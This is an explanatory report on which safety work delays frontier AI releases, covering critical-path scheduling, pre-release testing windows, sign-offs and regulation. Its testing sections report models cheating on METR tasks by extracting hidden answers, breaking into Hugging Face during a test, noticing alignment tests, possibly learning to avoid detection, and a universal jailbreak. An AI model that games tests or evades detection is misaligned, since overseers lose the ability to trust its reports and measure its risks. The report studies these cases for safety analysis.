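# Which safety work slows an AI lab down: critical-path and parallel safety work in frontier model development

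## What makes a safety task cost calendar time?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The companies that build them, usually called labs, also test them for dangerous abilities, build filters against misuse, guard the model files against theft and study how the models arrive at their outputs. This safety work takes resources, and labs compete with one another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 independent experts helped write, lists pressure to put speed ahead of risk management among the obstacles to handling AI risks well.

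How much faster a lab would move if it dropped safety work depends on which work it dropped. Some safety tasks, called gates, must finish before the lab may release a model, let its own staff use it or start training the next one, so cancelling a gate can bring one of those dates forward. Other safety work runs in parallel with development. Cancelling it frees researchers and computing power, but the model doesn't come out any sooner unless something else was waiting for those researchers or chips. Even a gate can take ten weeks without delaying anything. Explaining why requires a rough picture of how labs make models and a little scheduling theory from the 1950s.

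### How a lab makes a model

Staff first collect, clean and filter data. The developer then pretrains the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. During pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. This produces a base model, which has learned a great deal but makes a poor assistant.

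Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it further on chosen examples, or reward it for good outputs and penalise it for bad ones. They typically alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specification. Some testing is therefore part of training, and a lab that dropped it would not know whether the model worked.

The developer then combines the model with other software, such as a chat interface, web access and filters that block harmful requests or answers. These filters are safeguards, as are measures that protect the weights from theft. Next, the lab deploys the model externally, to customers or the public, or internally, to its own staff and systems, and continues to monitor and update it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, these stages often overlap, and outsiders know little about how labs develop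 and test their most advanced models, especially those used internally.

Anthropic's *System Card* of 1 September 2026 shows when some safety steps happen. It covers one model in two forms: Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic saved snapshots of the model during training (other developers call them checkpoints) and ran most of the card's evaluations on the final ones. Outside organisations tested different iterations, and their findings informed the launch decision. This decision is a sign-off, in which an authorised person or body agrees that a step may go ahead.

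The exact timing of the tests is less clear. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores developers' safety policies, quotes one policy's commitment to repeat evaluations when a model "nears or completes training". The policy scores 0% on evaluation frequency because it specifies no interval of time or computing power. The difference between "nears" and "completes" matters for scheduling because tests on a nearly finished model can run while training continues, whereas tests on the finished model can't start until training ends.

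### The critical path method

In December 1956 the chemical company DuPont asked an engineer, Morgan Walker, to see what he could do about scheduling. Kelley, Walker and Sayer (1989) recall in *The origins of CPM* that several friends told him nothing could be done. Early the next year he began working with James Kelley, a mathematician at the computer maker Remington Rand. Planners had been deciding which jobs a project needed, and in what order, at the same time as they set dates for them. *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (Kelley and Walker, 1959) separated the first activity, which it called planning, from the second, which it called scheduling.

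Dependencies determine the order of jobs. One job depends on another if it cannot start until the other has finished, as when builders must put up forms before they pour concrete. Dependencies can also arise for reasons other than engineering. Kelley and Walker point out that one job may create a safety hazard for another, so a planner has to make one of them wait. They also include the authorisation of funds in the diagram as a job. Pre-release tests and sign-offs can be included in the same way.

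The arithmetic takes two passes. Going forward from day 0, the planner works out how early each job can happen:

earliest start = the latest "earliest finish" among the jobs it depends on

earliest finish = earliest start + duration

The last of these finishes is the earliest possible end of the project. Going backward from that date gives the latest day on which each job can finish without delaying the end. The spare time left over is the job's float:

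float = latest finish − earliest start − duration

A job with no float is critical, and if it slips by a day, so does the project. Critical jobs form at least one unbroken chain from start to finish. Kelley and Walker first called this the "main chain". The developers of PERT, a similar method that the US Navy used for its Polaris missile, named it the "critical path". *Ten Best Practices*, scheduling guidance from the US Congress's audit office (GAO), still describes the critical path as the longest path through a programme's activities.

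Few jobs turn out to be critical. In the first live test of the critical-path method, on the construction of a $10 million chemical facility, about 10% were. The computed schedule showed only seven critical deliveries among 156, and three of those seven were missing from the list made by the project's regular schedulers. At DuPont's Louisville works, crews could do little or no maintenance during production because the material was self-detonating. The new method cut the average shutdown there from 125 hours to 93, mainly through better analysis. People who knew these plants well had misjudged what was holding them up, and outsiders' intuitions about AI labs are unlikely to be much better.

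Float doesn't show how much time a critical task adds to a project, because it is zero for every critical task. Stephen Devaux, a project-management consultant, proposed a measure called drag, which is how many days earlier the project would finish without the task. *The Drag Efficient* (Devaux, 2012) gives a rule for simple networks. A task off the critical path has no drag. A critical task with nothing running in parallel has drag equal to its full duration. If other tasks run in parallel, the critical task's drag is the smaller of its own duration and the smallest float among those tasks, because shortening the critical path by more than that float makes a parallel chain the longest path. In Devaux's example, a 20-day task adds only 3 days to the project, while a 5-day task adds 5.

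### An invented schedule

In an invented schedule, pretraining takes 90 days, post-training 40, final safety tests 14 and sign-off 3, each starting when the previous one ends. Another team spends 70 days building safeguards, starting on day 0, and sign-off can't start until both the safeguards and the tests are finished. A third team spends 120 days on an interpretability study, which tries to work out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, and no other task depends on the study.

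Post-training ends on day 130 and the tests end on day 144. The safeguards have been ready since day 70. Sign-off can start once both the tests and the safeguards are done, on day 144, and the model comes out on day 147. If the lab drops the tests, sign-off starts on day 130 and the model comes out on day 133, 14 days earlier. Dropping the safeguards wouldn't bring the release forward, because they had 74 days of float. Neither would dropping the study, the longest safety task in the plan, because it could run for a year without delaying the release.

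Suppose instead that the safeguards team cannot start until pretraining ends, perhaps because it needs the base model to develop its filters. Its 70 days of work then run from day 90 to day 160, and the release slips to day 163. Dropping the tests would no longer make the release earlier, because sign-off would still have to wait for the safeguards. Dropping the safeguards would remove 70 days of work but make the release only 16 days earlier, because sign-off would still have to wait until day 144 for the tests.

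| Task (invented example) | Duration in days | Drag if safeguard work starts on day 0 | Drag if it starts on day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 90 | 74 | 90 |
| Post-training | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Final tests | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Safeguard building | 70 | 0 | 16 |
| Sign-off | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Interpretability study | 120 | 0 | 0 |

The same staff do the same 14 days of testing in both versions, and only the start date of a different task changes. A task's length is therefore a poor guide to its drag, and whether a task is critical depends on the schedule around it. In this example, safeguard work that starts by day 74 is ready when the tests end and adds no time to the schedule. Each day's delay after that adds a day.

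The drag of a set of tasks can also differ from the sum of their individual drags. In the late-start version, dropping the tests saves nothing and dropping the safeguards saves 16 days, but dropping both saves 30, since sign-off could then begin on day 130. It is therefore wrong to infer that a lab's gates together cause little delay because each adds little or no time on its own. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and count the total length of all the safety tasks as delay.

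Uncertain durations make it even harder to tell which tasks cause delay. Suppose the tests and the safeguards are both due on day 144, and each independently has an even chance of finishing a week late. Sign-off can start on time only if both finish on time, so it has a 75% chance of starting a week late, and the average delay is 5.25 days. Without the tests, the average delay would be 3.5 days. The tests have no drag in the planned schedule, because the safeguards are due on the same day, yet they add an average of 1.75 days. Kelley and Walker made the general criticism of PERT that calculating with expected durations produces dates that are too early. Post-training seems a likely place for this problem, because developers repeat it until the results are good enough.

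### Two ways to shorten a schedule

One way to shorten a project is to add resources. Kelley and Walker gave each job a normal duration and a shorter, more expensive "crash" duration. Only the critical jobs are worth speeding up. In the first live test, their calculations showed that the project could finish two months early at no extra cost, and two months earlier still for a 1% rise in variable direct costs. Managers at the time tended to respond to delays by putting more people on everything, which Walker later called "commonplace and stupid" (Kelley and colleagues).

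These gains are limited, however, because shortening one task makes others critical. In the late-start version of the invented schedule, each day that extra engineers cut from the safeguards work brings the release forward by a day, until that work takes 54 days. The safeguards and the tests then finish together, so speeding up the safeguards alone doesn't bring the release any further forward. Devaux adds that some tasks hardly shrink when people join them. Hiring can't shorten a waiting period at all, since this is a fixed time after training during which a lab may not use a new model to develop more capable ones.

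The other way is to overlap tasks, starting one before the task it would normally follow has finished. In Kelley and Walker's diagrams, each job finishes before its successors begin, so a planner who wants overlap has to split the job into parts. Checkpoints make this possible for safety tests. In the early-start version, if the lab does ten days of testing on a checkpoint during post-training and leaves only four days for the final model, the release moves from day 147 to day 137. But if the last stretch of post-training changes how the model behaves, the early results may no longer hold, and the lab would have to repeat some of the tests. Overlap is worthwhile when late changes are small or when the early tests catch faults that would have been slower to fix at the end.

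### Release, internal use and the next training run

The critical path described so far ends at public release. A gate can also delay internal use or the next training run, and each of these has its own critical path.

A lab that releases a model late loses revenue and perhaps customers. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, describes a gate on public release. Anthropic had been improving the safeguards for "the past few months" and judged them robust enough for general release. A gate on internal use slows work that the lab's own researchers and engineers would have done faster with the new model, though customers may never notice. A delay to the next training run can push back every model after it.

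The same test can therefore have a different drag for each of the three. If staff in the invented lab may use the model from day 130, when post-training ends, the 14 days of testing delay the early-start release by 14 days but don't delay internal use. If lab policy also requires the tests before internal use, they delay both. Anthropic's practice looks closer to the first arrangement, at least in part. The Mythos 5.1 card reports findings from monitoring internal use alongside the pre-deployment evaluations, so staff evidently had the model before customers did. The card does not make clear which checks came before that internal use.

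Something other than safety work may be delaying the next training run. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building a very large data centre or power plant takes two to three. A lab that is waiting 14 months for a data centre could complete a two-month safety review a year before the data centre is ready. But xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, and Epoch notes that labs can also enlarge their training runs by giving training a bigger share of the chips they already own. If a run needs no new hardware, the two-month review might be the only thing delaying it.

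### Time, money and scarce resources

Safety work that adds no calendar time can still be expensive. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who worked on training of this kind at OpenAI, describes three burdens of aligning a model, which roughly means making it behave as its developers and users intend. Alignment can reduce the model's performance. It has development costs, such as researchers' time, computing power and payments to people who rate the model's answers. It also takes time between pretraining and deployment. For GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, this took about nine months. By the time of the essay, written in the early days of ChatGPT, Leike's team could produce a fairly good model in three months because it could reuse much of the data and code. Leike roughly guessed that the development cost of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained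 to follow instructions, was 5 to 20% of the cost of GPT-3 itself.

Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to untuned models of similar size, so even a lab with no interest in safety would have had good commercial reasons to do much of the same work. It would therefore be a mistake to count those nine months as time lost to safety. Drag measures how long a step holds up a release, but what a lab would gain by skipping the step also depends on whether it would have a product worth releasing without it.

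Devaux combines time and money by adding the cost of a task's resources to the cost of the delay it causes. By this measure, a week's work by a minimum-wage labourer on the critical path can cost more than a week's work by a Nobel laureate whose task has float. If each day of delay cost the invented lab $1 million, the final tests would cost $14 million plus wages and computing power in the early-start version, but only wages and computing power in the late-start version.

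Even with enough money, a lab often cannot get more computing power or skilled staff at short notice. The basic critical path calculation ignores such shortages and assumes that every job gets the people and equipment it needs. In one of Kelley and Walker's cases, the schedule called for 27 mechanics when only 8 were available, and fitting the work to the 8 made the critical path about 20% longer. An interpretability study that took chips or engineers away from post-training could delay a model in the same way, even if no release depended on its results.

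## How long do pre-release tests hold up a model?

Since the start of 2025, outside testers have had between three working days and four weeks with a new frontier model before its release, in the cases with public dates. Labs also test their own models, but most of the published dates are for outside testing. It is harder to establish how long a lab waited for the results. That wait depends partly on how much of the work could have been done earlier.

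### What an evaluation involves

An evaluation of dangerous capabilities tests for a specific risk, such as a model's ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon. Labs have tied release decisions to the results. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, compares the published policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve set conditions for halting deployment. OpenAI's policy bars it from releasing a model with "High" capability in biology or hacking until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm.

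Behaviour evaluations measure what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes one by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI ran Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, as an AI research agent and looked for signs that it was sabotaging safety research.

Testers need tasks hard enough to be informative. Recent models solve most of the hacking challenges that OpenAI collected years ago, so it tested GPT-5.6 on 63 that an earlier model had rarely solved. To test research skills, it gathered 41 real bugs that had taken its researchers hours or days to fix. Outside testers have the same problem and less money. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), the head of the testing company EquiStamp says that to make a harder version of one popular cybersecurity test, he would have to buy details of unpublished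 software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

Testers also need somewhere secure to run a model that can hack. The week before the Axios article, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a safety test. Preparation like this is slow and expensive, but labs can do most of it before the new model exists, and work done that early doesn't delay the release.

Elicitation, which means drawing out the model's full ability, can't start so early. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may look less capable than it is. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, reported in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that the launch version refused to design genetic sequences that evade DNA sellers' screening. A "railfree" version, with neither filters nor learned refusals, reliably found a working method, although a criminal would find it inconvenient.

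Testers also write software, called a scaffold, that lets the model use tools and work through a long task. They run the model, see where it failed, adjust the scaffold or the instructions and try again. Each round depends on the one before, so extra staff can speed up the work only to a limited extent. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) concludes that testers with three weeks or less usually lack time to design new methods, build custom scaffolds or rerun failed tests.

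The runs themselves can be long. One of AISI's tests is a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol completed it in 7 of 10 attempts, against 2 of 10 for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. With only ten attempts, a 70% success rate has a standard error of about 14.5 percentage points, and halving that error would take 40 attempts. The time this needs depends on how many attempts can run at once:

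testing time = number of runs × length of each run ÷ runs allowed at once

If a tester wants 200 runs of 12 hours each, they take ten days when only ten can run at a time, but 12 hours when all of them can run at once. Axios reports that outside researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly hit its usage limits, so a lab could shorten some tests just by raising the limit. Deeper access helps too. Charnock and colleagues note that testers need fewer samples for a statistically significant result if they can see the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words.

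Some testing takes far less time when it is spread across more chips. OpenAI used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an A100, an older AI chip, to search automatically for ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards. Ten thousand such chips would finish that in about three days. But a test still takes at least as long as its longest run, however many chips are used, and in one OpenAI evaluation GPT-5.6 Sol pursued software vulnerabilities for several days at a stretch. Testers can also limit the length of a run, as OpenAI did with a "Lite" version of one AI research test that gives the model five hours rather than ten. This saves time but changes what the test measures, because a model that needs eight hours will now fail.

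Tests that involve people are harder to speed up. SecureBio's virologists and molecular biologists questioned GPT-5.6 Sol in addition to the automated tests. Some labs also run uplift trials, in which volunteers attempt a task with or without the model's help and researchers compare the results. Anthropic did this with novices for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A lab can recruit the volunteers early, but they can't start until they have the model or something close to it.

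After the test runs finish, someone still has to check what the model did, because the result can depend on how evaluators detect and classify cheating. METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours) if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these a robust measurement.

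### How much time testers get

Several figures in the table come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that Claude Opus 4.6 researched and miclchen spot-checked. The list quotes system cards and METR's reports, but it deserves less trust than they do. The rows marked "history" predate 2025.

| Model and release date | Tester | Documented window | Source |
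|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 (history) | Outside experts | Recruitment began about seven months before release; no length of access given | miclchen |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 (history) | Outside red-teamers, who attack a model to find its faults | Early March to late June 2024 | miclchen |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 (history) | METR | 3 to 9 September | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | Access began a week before release | METR |
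| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks | OpenAI for the first figure, miclchen for the second |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | Access began four weeks before release | METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week | Charnock and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | AISI | Eight days from 13 November | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | AISI | Three working days | miclchen |
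| GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | SecureBio |

Fewer testing dates are public for later models. METR and SecureBio both tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its limited release on 26 June 2026, but neither METR's post nor SecureBio's summary gives the length of the testing window. AISI had no pre-release testing window for Claude Mythos 5.1, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Anthropic had earlier paused some external cyber evaluations after an incident partly caused by failures in its security controls.

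The best-known complaint about shrinking testing windows predates most of the entries in the table. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. The word "reckless" came from someone who was testing OpenAI's models at the time. OpenAI replied that safety was still a priority and pointed to its automated tools and its tests of "near final" models.

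The documented testing window for o3, which came out that same month, is longer than the newspaper's account suggests. OpenAI wrote in the model's system card that METR's work "spanned 15 days", whereas METR put it at three weeks. The two figures may agree, since three weeks contain 15 working days. The *Financial Times* could still have been right about other testers, and METR itself had received GPT-4.5 only a week before its release in February. Testing windows are much shorter than they were for GPT-4, but they haven't shortened steadily, since METR's access to OpenAI's main models grew during 2025 from that one week to four weeks for GPT-5.

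By July 2026 the complaints were no longer only about OpenAI. Some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. The article doesn't link these complaints to particular models, so they can't be checked against the published dates, but the short windows for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are consistent with them. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said that companies give access voluntarily and testers therefore "have to stay on their good side". He attributed both the short windows and the limited access to this.

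### The 20-business-day standard

These windows can be compared with the one in the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which sets out how developers of the most capable general-purpose models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The Code describes evaluations as integral to a model's entire lifecycle. One of its appendices, as miclchen quotes it, calls at least 20 business days (four weeks, barring public holidays) "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods".

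Of the access windows in the table since 2025, only METR's for GPT-5 reached that length. AISI had Opus 4.6 for three working days, less than a sixth of that length, and SecureBio had GPT-5.5 for six weekdays.

The standard has exceptions. The word "most" allows simpler tests. According to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories can also go without independent outside evaluators if they have already shown that the model is comparably safe, or if they have made reasonable efforts to find qualified evaluators and failed. A short testing period with one outside tester also doesn't prove that a lab broke the Code, because the lab's own staff may have spent much longer on the same risk.

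Charnock and colleagues favour longer windows but acknowledge two drawbacks. A longer window may delay the release, and the model may change so much during the 20 days that customers get a different version from the one the testers studied. The second problem gives labs a reason to test late, when the model has settled, but testing late increases the risk of delay.

### Why a window is not a delay

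Other launch work goes on while testers have the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the company collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before releasing the model. If collecting that feedback, finishing the safeguards or preparing the servers would have taken until the same date anyway, then SecureBio's tests didn't delay the release. Tests can also continue after the release. Red-teamers worked on GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024, but the model came out on 13 May, so at least the last six weeks of their work can't have delayed it.

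A launch date can also set the length of the testing window. If a lab has already announced an event or promised customers a date, testers get whatever days are left, and dropping their tests wouldn't make the model come out sooner. In that case, a short window is a sign that the lab refused to delay the launch for more testing.

Public dates can put limits on a test's drag, the delay it causes. The useful ones are the day the final checkpoint was ready, the day of the last test result and the day of release. Tests done before the final checkpoint exists cost no time, because the lab had nothing to release yet. So:

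maximum drag = date of last result − date the final checkpoint was ready

If testing started after the checkpoint was ready, the start of testing replaces the checkpoint date. The minimum is usually zero, since outsiders rarely know what else the lab was waiting for. The gap between the last result and the release can sometimes settle the matter:

float = date of release − days needed for sign-off − date of last result

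In an invented example, testers start on 25 May with an early version of the model, and the final checkpoint is ready on 1 June. The last test result arrives on 10 June, and the lab releases the model on 20 June. The testers work for 16 days, but only the nine days after 1 June could delay the release. If sign-off takes four days, the lab could release the model on 14 June. The tests therefore have six days of float and a drag of zero, and something else delays the release until 20 June.

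That "something else" might be a repair. If the tests exposed a fault that took engineers six days to fix, the tests themselves weren't slow, but without them the lab would have released the model sooner, with the fault in it. Outsiders can't tell a repair from an unrelated delay by the dates alone.

The next table applies this to three real models. None of the labs published the date of its final checkpoint, so the maximum drag is calculated as if the checkpoint was ready when testing began. For GPT-5, the dates of METR's first access and preliminary results come from miclchen. The day counts include both the first and last day of each window and are not adjusted for public holidays.

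| Model and tester | Window | Maximum drag | Days from end of window to release | End of a 20-business-day window with the same start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, METR | 10 July to 1 August 2025 | 23 days | 6 | 6 August, the day before release |
| Claude Opus 4.5, AISI | 13 to 20 November 2025 | 8 days | 4 | 10 December, 16 days after release |
| GPT-5.5, SecureBio | 2 to 9 April 2026 | 8 days | 14 | 29 April, 6 days after release |

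The maximum for GPT-5 is probably too high. METR received its *first* checkpoint on 10 July, which implies that later ones followed, and each day of training after that date lowers the maximum. For GPT-5.5, the two weeks between the end of SecureBio's access and the release are more informative. If SecureBio delivered its findings on the last day of access and sign-off took five days, its testing could have run nine days longer without delaying the release.

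The last column shows roughly how much the European standard would have delayed each release. If OpenAI had given SecureBio 20 business days from 2 April and waited for the results, GPT-5.5 would have come out at least six days later, plus any time needed for sign-off. GPT-5's release date left room for the full period, but only a day to act on the results. Opus 4.5 would have been delayed by over two weeks. Starting earlier would have reduced any delay in each case, if an earlier checkpoint had been good enough to test.

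Test results can delay a release longer than the testing itself. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra earlier in 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, according to The Next Web (2026). A longer or shorter testing window would have made little difference, since the lab was responding to what the model could do. These release dates also don't reflect tests done before a lab's own staff may use a model, such as the "blocking alignment evaluation" that OpenAI now requires for models like Astra.

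### What short windows miss

A few hours can be enough to find a serious flaw. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, meaning a technique that gets past the model's safeguards across many kinds of request. OpenAI changed the safeguards and said that its own external red-teaming confirmed the fix. It then launched the model even though AISI couldn't properly test the final configuration. Transformer doesn't blame lack of time for this, but a tight schedule leaves little room for a second round of testing.

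Other dangers take longer to find. One person who tested GPT-4 reportedly told the *Financial Times* that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. This is a single anonymous recollection about a model from 2023, and testers have better tools now. But if it is accurate, none of the testing windows since 2025 would have been long enough to find those capabilities, and neither would 20 business days.

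More often, a short test leads to a weak conclusion. METR found in 2024 that OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini did no better on its tasks than the best public models, but it could not confidently put an upper limit on their abilities. METR had a similar reservation about o3. A TechCrunch article about the limited testing time quotes its explanation that it had used only simple scaffolds and expected more effort to produce higher scores. A hurried test therefore shows the least a model can do, and a low score offers little reassurance that it can't do more.

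Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, reached no formal conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6. It received a first checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. According to the system card, as miclchen quotes it, Apollo expected that developing the experiments it needed would take "a significant amount of time" and decided not to give a formal assessment. Apollo has since indicated that it had less time than those dates suggest. Apollo's testing added no delay because Anthropic released the model without its judgement on whether the model was deceptive.

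Some of the testing of GPT-5.6 Sol came after OpenAI had released it to a limited set of organisations. SecureBio tested the model's biology safeguards at that stage and found that it refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%. Because OpenAI released the model in stages, this result arrived while access was still limited or soon afterwards, but the first customers already had the model.

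More testing time wouldn't have fixed every problem. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in METR's tests, and a longer window would have produced more runs with the same problem. Apollo found that the model mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The new model might have noticed less often, or it might have noticed without writing it down. METR's larger worry is that future models will appear better behaved because training has taught them to avoid detection. It thinks no traditional pre-release test, however long, could check for this, because testers would need deep access to the lab's internal systems.

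## How long do sign-offs and outside approvals take?

Once the test results are in, someone has to decide whether the model may go ahead. Labs rarely publish the dates of these decisions, but the gap between outside testing and release was four to 14 days for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If the labs waited for the outside results before deciding, each model's sign-off and any last repairs together took no longer than that gap.

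The decision itself may take only hours. Preparing the evidence takes days or weeks, and a refusal can delay a model for months.

### Who decides

Each lab's safety policy sets out who decides and what evidence they use. Anthropic's 2025 policy set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger protection, and listed the safeguards each one required. Staff compiled a Capability Report with the test results and their argument that the model was still far enough below the thresholds. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then made the final decision.

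Anthropic has since rewritten the policy around periodic risk reports. Version 3.2, from April 2026, gives new powers to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's directors. The trust can request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. These changes help the trustees check the evidence but don't let them veto a release.

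Under the framework OpenAI published in April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. It then makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders accept or reject. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the leaders' decision. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that this committee could halt a release even if the model was below the framework's risk thresholds.

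Google DeepMind relies on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If a model reaches one of the "critical capability levels" in the company's framework, a corporate governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release. The February 2025 version of the framework gave the company's AGI Safety Council as an example of such a body. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended the requirement to some large-scale internal uses.

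At all three companies, then, the people who decide work for the developer or sit on its board.

### How long a refusal lasts

Staff can write most of a capability report while the tests are running. Only the last results, the final edits and the decision have to wait until the tests end, so a report that takes six weeks to write may add just two or three days to the critical path.

A refusal usually means "not yet". The lab has to add safeguards, retrain the model or restrict who can use it, and then ask again. Nobody can say in advance how long that will take. If the model passes the second time, the average delay is:

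average delay = decision time + chance of refusal × (repair time + time for a second decision)

Suppose each decision takes one day and the lab refuses one model in ten, which then needs 60 days of repairs and a second one-day decision. The average delay is 1 + 0.1 × 61, or 7.1 days. Making decisions instantly would save 1.1 days, while approving every model the first time would save 6.1. A lab in a hurry would therefore save much more time by making its decisions more lenient than by making them faster.

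Real delays can be longer than 60 days. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company held its Mythos model back for four months for safety reasons (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). He was defending the company's record at the time, and some of those months may have gone on work the launch needed anyway.

In November 2026 Anthropic put off pretraining its next generation of models because it had decided that they required better alignment and security than it had at the time. The delay was at least six weeks, from November to January, according to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Amodei called six weeks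 "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

One commenter on StanislavKrym's post was less impressed, suggesting that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. If so, some or all of the six weeks was float. To tell how much time Anthropic gave up, outsiders would need to know how Anthropic was using its chips and when the run would otherwise have started.

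### Safety reports that come late or not at all

A lab can approve a release without publishing the evidence for it. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 but didn't publish its model card, a summary of the model's tests and limits, until about three weeks later. Google said the March release was experimental and that it had already tested the model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 with no safety report. It told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model and so wouldn't get its own system card.

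Neither release waited for the document. At most, the labs saved the time needed to finish writing it. But outsiders couldn't check the safety testing when the models came out, and no report was ever due for GPT-4.1.

Labs now have less freedom to do this. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required developers to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model. The law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it (more than 10^26 operations), so a company can't avoid the duty by saying that its model isn't at the frontier. The report is now a condition of release, but a small one, because developers can publish it on release day and no official has to approve it first.

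### What the law requires

SB 53 relies on companies to design and disclose their own safety practices, and government bodies check the disclosures. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that the law is meant to produce evidence about AI risks without locking in rules that may soon be outdated. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

| Rules in December 2026 | What the developer must do | Must an official approve the release? |
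|---|---|---|
| US federal | No general duty to test a frontier model before release; some labs have made voluntary commitments | No |
| California (SB 53) | Publish a safety framework and a transparency report for each new frontier model; report serious incidents | No |
| European Union (AI Act) | Notify the European Commission about the most capable general-purpose models; evaluate them, reduce their risks and keep documentation | No, but the Commission can later require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model |

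The European rules require developers to assess and reduce serious risks. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice also commit to going ahead only if they judge those risks acceptable, but they don't have to wait for the Commission to agree.

### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

The US government has influenced at least one release without a law requiring approval. On 24 June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the Trump administration had asked the company to offer its next model to a short list of trusted partners first. The government would approve access "customer by customer" during this preview. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The request came out of talks with the White House offices responsible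 for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy. Officials were worried about how people could misuse a sufficiently capable model.

The limited release of GPT-5.6 went ahead on 26 June, two days after Altman's message, so the request did little to delay the first customers. It did delay those who weren't on the list, but how long depends on when OpenAI would otherwise have given them access. OpenAI might have released such a capable model in stages anyway.

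Case-by-case approval also creates a queue. If officials cleared, hypothetically, ten customers each working day, the 200th would wait four weeks. More staff could shorten the queue, but the request was informal and the officials had no statutory deadline to meet.

### Amodei's proposal

Amodei wants to put such powers into law. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June he called for mandatory testing, which would go further than President Trump's executive order on AI. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published the same month, proposes giving the government power to stop or discourage the release of models with a serious chance of causing a catastrophe.

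The comparison was with aviation, where aircraft must pass inspection before carrying passengers. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and are also financially large, for example with AI revenue above $500 million.

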